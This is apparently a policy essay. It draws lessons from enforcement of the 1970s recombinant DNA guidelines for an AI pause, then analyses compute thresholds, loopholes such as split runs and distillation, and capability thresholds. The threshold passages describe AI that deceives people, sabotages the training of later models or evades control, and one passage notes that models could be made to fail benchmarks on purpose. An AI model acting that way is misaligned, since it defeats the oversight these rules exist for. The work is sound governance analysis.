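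Boyer called his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there called Ullrich, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. Ullrich began using the plasmid that month. He had been in the United States for six months, and later testified that he had not known the difference between approval and certification. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

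On February 4 Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that NIH had not certified pBR322. By UCSF's account they made no new clones after that, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had. On March 1 William Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, told Goodman plainly that scientists could not yet use the plasmid. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

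In mid-March, Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH. Rutter later testified that they agreed to destroy the clones and decided against a formal report. According to UCSF, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on April 18. The group announced its success at a press conference on May 23, and its paper in *Science* the next month described work with pMB9. New data that May showed that pBR322, which the UCSF scientists had used without permission, was among the safest plasmids available and safer than pMB9. NIH certified pBR322 on July 7.

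UCSF's biosafety committee heard of the violation only in May, when a technician passed rumors on to its chairman. Gartland apparently learned of it on September 9, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called with questions. Wade's article appeared on September 30, and Rutter had to explain the matter at a Senate hearing in November. In January 1978 the biosafety committee told NIH that it had "no satisfactory explanation" for the work after February 4. The investigations at UCSF and NIH ended with "no further action."

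The matter came up again when the University of California sued Eli Lilly over patents on insulin genes. In December 1995 a federal judge found that the scientists had knowingly violated the guidelines after February 4 and had kept purified DNA from the clones. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed the DNA, but the judge did not believe them, because in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters recording a decision to keep it. Gilbert, their old rival, testified as an expert that the DNA sequences in the *Science* paper matched the ones from pBR322. The judge concluded that both the paper and the patent used data from the forbidden plasmid.

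The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate about commercial motives. Goodman's notes showed that he had approached Lilly and Genentech within two weeks of learning that the cloning had worked. Cook-Deegan observes that the decision raises doubts about whether the first investigations, which had missed much of this, were adequate.

Because of this conduct, the judge ruled that the university could not enforce its patent on the rat work. The appeals court reversed that ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (Lourie, 1997), though the disputed claims remained invalid because they did not adequately describe the genes they covered. The court accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used." But the procedure worked with either plasmid, so the court held that a patent examiner would not have cared which one the scientists used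 or whether they had followed NIH's guidelines. Apart from bad publicity, then, the only serious penalty for the violation was the overturned ruling, which came 18 years later in a lawsuit the university itself had brought.

Approval was also too slow for the pace of research. The advisory committee met about every three months, while the laboratories racing to clone insulin sometimes worked around the clock. UCSF learned of NIH's decisions through telephone calls between scientists. Anyone running an exemption system for AI could prevent a mistake like Ullrich's original one by publishing a single current list of what is permitted, though a list would not have prevented the work that continued after February 4.

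### A missing document and two patients abroad

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that developed the guidelines and considered the dangers "imaginary." Soon after the UCSF story broke, the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his recombinant DNA experiments. His grants for that work were on hold for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. Both concluded that his laboratory had always complied with the guidelines. Cook-Deegan blames NIH, Harvard and Thomas jointly for the missing agreement.

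Thomas admitted that he "misspoke" when he told Harvard's biosafety committee that NIH was holding up his grants until the committee approved his laboratory. Cook-Deegan regards the claim as an attempt to pressure the committee. Still, Thomas lost more over a missing document than the UCSF scientists did over a real violation.

Martin Cline, who headed a department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), received the heaviest penalties. In May 1979 he asked the university to let him try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. The UCLA committee responsible for protecting patients and the one responsible for applying the recombinant DNA guidelines at first waited for each other. Cline and his colleagues then decided to avoid the guidelines by cutting the DNA into fragments before giving it to patients, so it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan thinks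 this arguably made the treatment both more dangerous and less likely to work. As with the synthetic insulin gene, the legal definition had little to do with the risk.

In July 1980, before the UCLA committee had decided on his proposal, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassemia, in which the body makes too little working hemoglobin. He used recombinant DNA, although he had told the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished treating the girl. Rumors reached NIH, and Cline denied them when a bioethicist there telephoned him. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

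NIH's rules applied to Cline's work abroad. The guidelines covered any experiment with molecules made with federal research money, and the rules on human subjects applied to UCLA's researchers wherever they worked. Cline resigned as head of his department, and NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he had to attach the report on his conduct to any request for NIH funding, or for permission to work with recombinant DNA or human subjects. Both patients lived for more than a decade, with the help of other treatments. Cook-Deegan considers the violation of the patients' rights much more serious than the breach of the DNA guidelines, so the penalties are weak evidence of how severely NIH would have punished a breach of the guidelines alone.

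### The gap for private industry

None of these sanctions could be imposed on a company that paid for its own research. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to close this gap, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year. More than 100 witnesses testified, but the sponsors disagreed on many provisions. Talbot reports that no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

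Cook-Deegan attributes the loss of momentum partly to lobbying by scientists and to a growing belief that the danger was small. The first cloning successes, including UCSF's, also drew attention to the benefits. UCSF had announced its success in May without mentioning the violation. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have acted differently if the violation had come out that spring, so the scientists' silence may have helped keep the industry unregulated.

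Some state and local governments acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to the more hazardous classes of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To study the question, it appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. New York, Maryland and several towns besides Cambridge also made the guidelines mandatory. Talbot's list of these places does not include South San Francisco, where Genentech had its warehouse.

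Stanford University applied in November 1974 to patent the basic method of gene splicing. In 1976 Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors, said that Stanford intended to make companies follow the guidelines as a condition of a license. Critics suspected that the condition was mainly a justification for the patent. Yi finds little evidence that anyone regulated the technology effectively during the cloning races that followed.

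In January 1980, NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme under which they could register experiments, ask NIH to certify new hosts and vectors, and have it check the membership of their biosafety committees. NIH promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees.

The most important reviews concerned production. Under the 1978 guidelines, certain experiments with more than ten liters of culture needed approval from the director of NIH, and commercial production would soon exceed that volume. Companies had no legal duty to seek approval, but several submitted plans for making insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon, and NIH approved them after the advisory committee studied them. In April 1980 NIH published containment recommendations for large-scale work. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) notes that work on the insulin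 product had begun before any federal guidelines for large-scale work existed. The drug went on sale after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1982.

Like a computing limit, the ten-liter rule used a quantity that officials could measure easily but that was a poor measure of danger. Exceeding it led to a review of the particular organism and factory, and the companies that asked for approval got it. Developers would accept a computing limit that worked this way much more easily than a flat ban, but it would need reviewers who could judge what developers showed them.

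### Why companies cooperated

Companies had good reasons to follow rules they could legally have ignored. Walters, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, writes that NIH's director encouraged the advisory committee to review industrial plans until other agencies, in this case the FDA, had built up their own expertise. Fredrickson believed that these reviews helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Companies that wanted to sell a new kind of drug to a nervous public also stood to gain from NIH's approval.

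The possibility of a law mattered too. Cook-Deegan paraphrases Fredrickson as saying that scientists who disliked the advisory committee should consider what Congress had in mind. Cook-Deegan also reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily, and that scientists understood they could lose public trust if they broke them. Many of the people doing companies' work also held university posts. Boyer's laboratory did some of Genentech's early cloning at UCSF, which depended on NIH grants.

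Cooperating had also become easier. NIH created the voluntary scheme a year after lowering most of the containment levels, so the 51 companies agreed to much lighter rules than those of 1976. There is no way to know how many would have volunteered if the rules had required them to have a P4 laboratory.

### How much the record proves

Cook-Deegan judges the guidelines a "remarkable success" that scientists mostly respected. There are no known violations of the moratorium that preceded them, and only two of the guidelines, by the UCSF group and by Cline. Walters points to money as one explanation. The government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, and scientists knew they could lose their grants for a breach. Perhaps the best evidence is Thomas, who thought the guidelines pointless but followed them anyway. Reputation mattered as well. More than 15 years after Cline's experiments,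 Cook-Deegan wrote that nearly all molecular biologists would recognize his name.

There may well have been other breaches that nobody reported, however. NIH's recombinant DNA office described itself as "desperately understaffed." It took a journalist to expose the UCSF violation and rumors among scientists to expose Cline's. Yi cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

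The record is even harder to interpret because the organisms were apparently harmless, so a secret violation would probably have made nobody ill and left no trace. If the early fears had been right, the UCSF clones might have done harm in the month or more before Ullrich destroyed them, however well other labs had followed the rules.

Grants and peer pressure seem to have secured routine compliance from people who had much to lose and little to gain by cheating. They worked less well on the UCSF scientists, who were close to a famous discovery and kept working with the forbidden clones after learning the rule. Cook-Deegan suspects that stricter or less flexible guidelines would have led to more violations. This kind of enforcement might be adequate for low-hazard AI work, where an occasional breach would do little harm. It would be a poor way to enforce the limit on frontier training, because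 the rewards for cheating would be far larger and a single violation could defeat the limit's purpose.

A government enforcing an AI pause would also lack NIH's main source of power, which was the ability to withdraw research grants. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training runs, as Genentech paid for its insulin work, and do not need those grants. A binding pause would require the kind of law Congress failed to pass in 1977, with its own penalties.

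## Setting a computing limit below which training is free

Drafters of a law to pause frontier AI begin with computation mainly because developers have to be able to tell whether a training run is forbidden before they start it. A developer decides how many chips to use and for how long, so it can estimate the total FLOP in advance. Officials can check the estimate by counting the chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the figures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It acknowledges that limiting ability directly would be better than limiting compute. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*,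 add that tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

Computation is still only a rough guide to danger. With good data and algorithms, a small run can produce a better model than a large one. Researchers also know much more about how FLOP relates to ability in pretraining than in post-training or inference.

### Reporting limits and bans

The first computing limit to take effect was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. President Trump later revoked it.

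The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies above 10^26. Developers must publish information about such a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law bans training above its figure, so setting the figure too low would mainly create extra paperwork.

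A mistake in the draft treaty's figures would have more serious consequences. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body made an exception. For a run in between, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

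The older models that would stay in use include 50 to 100 that were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. But nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model that predates the treaty. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster of AI chips with more speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit.

| FLOP | Rule | What happens above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
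|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty, post-training of older models | Ban | 73 days |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty | Ban | 2 years |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, testing, risk reduction | 20 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Publication, incident reports | 200 years |

The treaty deliberately sets its upper limit low, at 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. It describes the upper limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. The lower limit is a gamble that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even if someone illegally improves the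 algorithms. Scher and colleagues report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

### Working out how long a run takes

The times in the table come from a simple formula:

FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend some of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform:

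16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At this speed, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would use up the free allowance of 10^22 operations in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. They would take a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the ban at 10^24.

If the treaty converted all operations to their 16-bit equivalent, a developer could switch to 8-bit numbers and do twice as many operations before reaching the limit. To close this loophole, the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

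The formula also shows why a limit on each run does little to restrain a large company. With 100,000 H100s, a company could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 100 seconds, so it could do about 850 a day, each below the level at which the treaty requires approval.

### How better algorithms lower the limit

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. A limit meant to hold ability constant would have to fall just as fast. If it began at 10^24 FLOP, it would be 10^24 ÷ 3^t after t years, which is 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and 10^22 after a little over four. By then a free, week-long run on 16 H100s could produce a model as capable as the strongest one the treaty allowed at the start.

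Several other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three figures, all between about three and four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of published estimates, puts the gain for pretraining at several times a year.

But the estimate by Ho and colleagues covers 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pretraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation, and finds that the computation needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. The table below applies these rates to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

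| Yearly gain | Equivalent limit after one year | After two years | Time until it falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 20 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 13 to 14 months |

The higher estimates are probably too high for a pause. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to the tests used for comparison. Some of the gain may also come from distilling stronger models, and a pause would cut off the supply of stronger models. Still, a developer trying to get around the limit could use post-training, so an estimate that leaves it out is too low. Anyone setting a limit should treat a threefold gain as the optimistic case. Even at that rate, the treaty's 2025 figure would have to be about two-thirds lower by now to give the same protection.

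Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold reduction in the computation needed, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A yearly reduction in the limit, fixed in advance, would not account for such jumps. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. They note that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's computing threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

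The drawback of lowering the limits is that the free allowance shrinks too. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the limit of 10^22 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^20 after four years, and a single H100 could reach that in a day and a half. Inspectors would then have to watch individual computers. If the limit stayed at 10^22, the free runs would produce stronger models every year. The only other way to protect the exemption is to slow the improvement in algorithms, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training.

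### Measuring the result of pretraining instead

The limit on perplexity that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed would avoid part of this problem. It applies to a model's skill at predicting text, so a developer with a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner and have to stop there. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in a response to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure, also called loss, is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not cover the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

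Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules. The limit would work best as a second check on runs already under supervision, since officials cannot measure perplexity by counting chips.

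### Splitting a run

A developer could try to avoid the limit by spreading one large run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if slow connections between them did not reduce efficiency. At a tenth of that efficiency, they would need 73 days. The chips would cost about $50 million, which a large company could afford and a government could afford easily.

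The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips work together on one job. It also bars owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. These rules make a split training run clearly illegal, but they don't make one easy to find.

The memory limit is meant to make splitting a training run across sites less useful. In a common form of distributed training, each site trains a full copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. The copy has to fit in the site's memory, so a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, also limits the size of the model. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, so the largest model a site can train is much smaller than the largest it can run.

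In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks a memory limit might be enough, but lists harsher measures in case it is not. Governments could lower the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites, or ask internet providers to look for traffic from distributed training runs, though competent violators might be able to disguise it. Distributed training is also improving, and one group that Barnett cites has already pretrained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

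Developers can also split a run over time. The draft treaty sets its limits for each run, and its definitions do not add up successive runs on the same model. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore post-train a model for a week, stop just short of 10^22 FLOP and start again. A better rule would count all the computation used to train a model, including the training of any model it was built from. California's law does something like this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run.

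### Distillation

Distillation is harder to count because the rule must specify how much of the stronger model's computation to count toward the weaker one's total. One option is to count only the computation used to produce the outputs. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights would use about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens of training text. That is only 2 percent of the free allowance, so counting it would deter almost nobody.

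The opposite choice is to count all the computation that went into the stronger model toward the new model's total. A small medical model that learned from even a few pages of a chatbot's answers would then be over the limit. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, so many developers would break this rule without knowing it. The rule could exempt models that start from random weights and learn only from text written before chatbots were common, but such models would know nothing about recent events or discoveries.

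The draft treaty avoids the choice. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would see all the training data and could refuse any method of generating it that was not on the approved list. Below that figure, distillation would be unrestricted. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, so this is less reckless than it might seem. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that slower progress in the United States would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distill from. While a pause holds, the strongest existing models limit what distillation can achieve. The danger is that their abilities will spread to small, cheap models that anyone can run.

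### Post-training of open-weight models

If a pause counted computation the way California does, nobody could legally adapt a model that was already over the limit. A hospital that briefly trained such a model, even an open-weight one, on its own terminology would be breaking the law. The draft treaty therefore gives older models a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, above the 10^22 at which approval is necessary. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but that governments can prevent large modifications.

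The Machine Intelligence Research Institute may be too confident about the post-training limit. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in 73 days, compared with two years for the limit on new models, and so has time to go well past it. The developer would be starting from a model that someone else had trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. The institute acknowledges that the effect of post-training on ability is uncertain. This limit has the least evidence behind it of all the treaty's figures, and a cautious regulator would set it lower until tests showed how much a run of that size can add to a model's ability.

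### More computation at inference

A model can also do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer before it answers or if people give it better instructions (prompts). Neither would count toward any limit, because the draft treaty's definition of a training run covers only work that changes a model's weights.

The treaty has no FLOP limit for inference, but the limit on chips would restrict it indirectly. Barnett observes that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. This argument weakens as models get more efficient. Monitoring also would not prevent a company from running thousands of copies of a model on AI research in its own data center, unless inspectors had the power to stop that use.

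### Can small-scale research stay free?

Most small training runs are harmless in themselves, but researchers use them to find better training methods, and a better method makes every other run below the limit more powerful. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the approved list would keep new methods out. Nobody would check the methods in smaller runs, so a researcher could develop a new algorithm with little computation and save it for the end of the pause or for a secret project.

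Some evidence suggests that a computing limit would itself slow this research. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarizes a study by the MIT FutureTech group, reports that most of the gains in pretraining efficiency over the past decade came from innovations that save more as runs get larger. Innovations that help equally at every size accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement. If this is right, a ban on large runs would remove much of the benefit of better algorithms, and small runs would gain less than the usual estimates imply.

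In the short term, though, small-scale research can make up for much of a delay in large training runs. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is forecast to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Lifland attributes the small effect to research and development continuing during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models, so the postponed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

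Amodei had a different purpose, which was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, since six weeks may be enough to improve security without slowing the technology much.

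A limit on a company's total research computing would slow progress more directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing that a company may spend on making its models more capable, with independent auditors verifying the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AIs doing AI research) by a year. The cap would apply to small experiments as well as large ones, so a company could not avoid it by doing 850 small runs a day.

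Experiments are only one ingredient of progress, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The example company in Larsen and Dean's proposal spends 64 percent of its computing on capabilities research. Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting this to 15 percent would roughly halve the pace of progress if labor, whether human or AI, stayed the same. More AI labor would offset some of the slowdown. The formula's exponents are assumptions, but restricting experiments would plausibly slow progress considerably without stopping it.

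A reasonable exemption would therefore treat small-scale research differently depending on who does it. Universities, hospitals and hobbyists could train small models without permission, because they have too little computing power to test many ideas for frontier systems. Frontier companies' small experiments would count toward a company-wide cap. This would leave some risk that an academic discovers an advance as important as the transformer. Removing that risk would require a government to restrict what academics may study, as Scher and colleagues propose, and many people who support a pause would think that goes too far.

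### Can inference on existing models stay free?

The draft treaty leaves existing models in use on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett, who helped write it, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. Some existing models may already meet this definition. Tadepalli reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because the company also gave its researchers more computing power, but even that share could be substantial help.

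One answer is to exempt inference for everything except AI research. The waiting period that Amodei proposes is a mild version of this rule. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long it would delay superintelligence. The paper attributes the short delay to research continuing with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

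*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a stricter option, a freeze, in which regulators would choose a level of ability and forbid the use of any model above it for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, a freeze would not expire for each model. Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine a freeze or a waiting period with a cap on research computing. Combining a cap with a freeze seems the better design for a frontier pause, since the cap would slow research immediately and the freeze would keep stronger models from offsetting the slowdown.

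Either rule depends on knowing what a model is doing. In a large data center, inspectors might look for forbidden kinds of work or verify that the chips run only approved models. Barnett expects that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to extend this monitoring to every small cluster able to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because nobody has found a way to prove that no copy remains.

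A government may have no practical way to withdraw the exemption for open-weight models. The weights of the largest ones take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that anyone could keep outside monitored sites. If one of these models proved dangerous, inspectors would have to search for clusters much smaller than those the treaty was designed to find.

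## Setting capability thresholds and the conditions attached to them

Whether an existing model is too dangerous to leave in use depends on what it can do. The FLOP used to train it are at best a rough guide to how dangerous it is, and they don't indicate the kind of danger. A compute limit applies in the same way to a large training run on computer code and an equally large one on virus genomes.

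A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a model moves to a stricter tier. Most proposals focus on four abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, automating AI research, and acting autonomously against the wishes of the people in charge.

### How developers and lawmakers word their thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. To cross the higher one, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions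 of dollars and some recent PhDs, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at the "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

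OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a level below Critical, called "High." It defines High abilities as ones that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical abilities as ones that could open new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

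Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computation each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

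Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a threshold at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023, which would probably require automating more than 75 percent of research tasks. Though defined differently, the two thresholds are equivalent in Anthropic's example. Three years of algorithmic progress in one year would be a 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3), and the usual tripling of computation would make it 81-fold.

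OpenAI's High level for AI research is much easier to reach. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable engineer as an assistant would. Reaching this level triggers only security controls.

Autonomy is the hardest of the four to define. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive people on their own. The concern is sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance by corrupting the training of the next model. Since the threshold depends partly on access, the same model could be above it inside an AI company and below it in a bakery. A regulator would therefore have to consider where a model is used as well as its test results.

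Some laws already refer to capabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The largest developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to assess this risk, but the law lets them choose the thresholds.

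This deference arose because the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both laws, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on Congress to go further and require outside testing of every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. For now the United States has a voluntary framework under an executive order of June 2. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the administration prepared it with comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but did not publish it. Start-ups without access to the framework cannot plan around any threshold it sets.

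When a model crosses a threshold in a company's framework, the company usually adds safeguards and continues development. On November 30 OpenAI proposed the same principle for the whole industry, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if each company judges its own safeguards, but the threshold is a real limit if an outside body judges them and can refuse to let development continue.

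Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time. The current policy promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A binding pause would remove that concern because every developer would have to stop at the same threshold.

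### Three ways to measure ability

One way to set a threshold is to use a general index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. It estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the increase from 169 to 174 represents about four months of progress at that rate.

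An index like this suits a frontier pause because drafters could forbid any model that scores above 174. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the index to adjust how much computing a company must devote to outside customers. They would include private benchmarks so that developers cannot train for the test. But a developer could make its model fail both public and private benchmarks to stay below a limit.

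Models with similar index scores can also differ in important ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI's staff graded models on tasks from their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on the index. The index does not measure particular dangers either. A model that is unusually good at virology and mediocre at everything else would have an unremarkable average.

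Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI's Pachocki favors, has worse gaps as a general index. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Without a correction, Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than they are.

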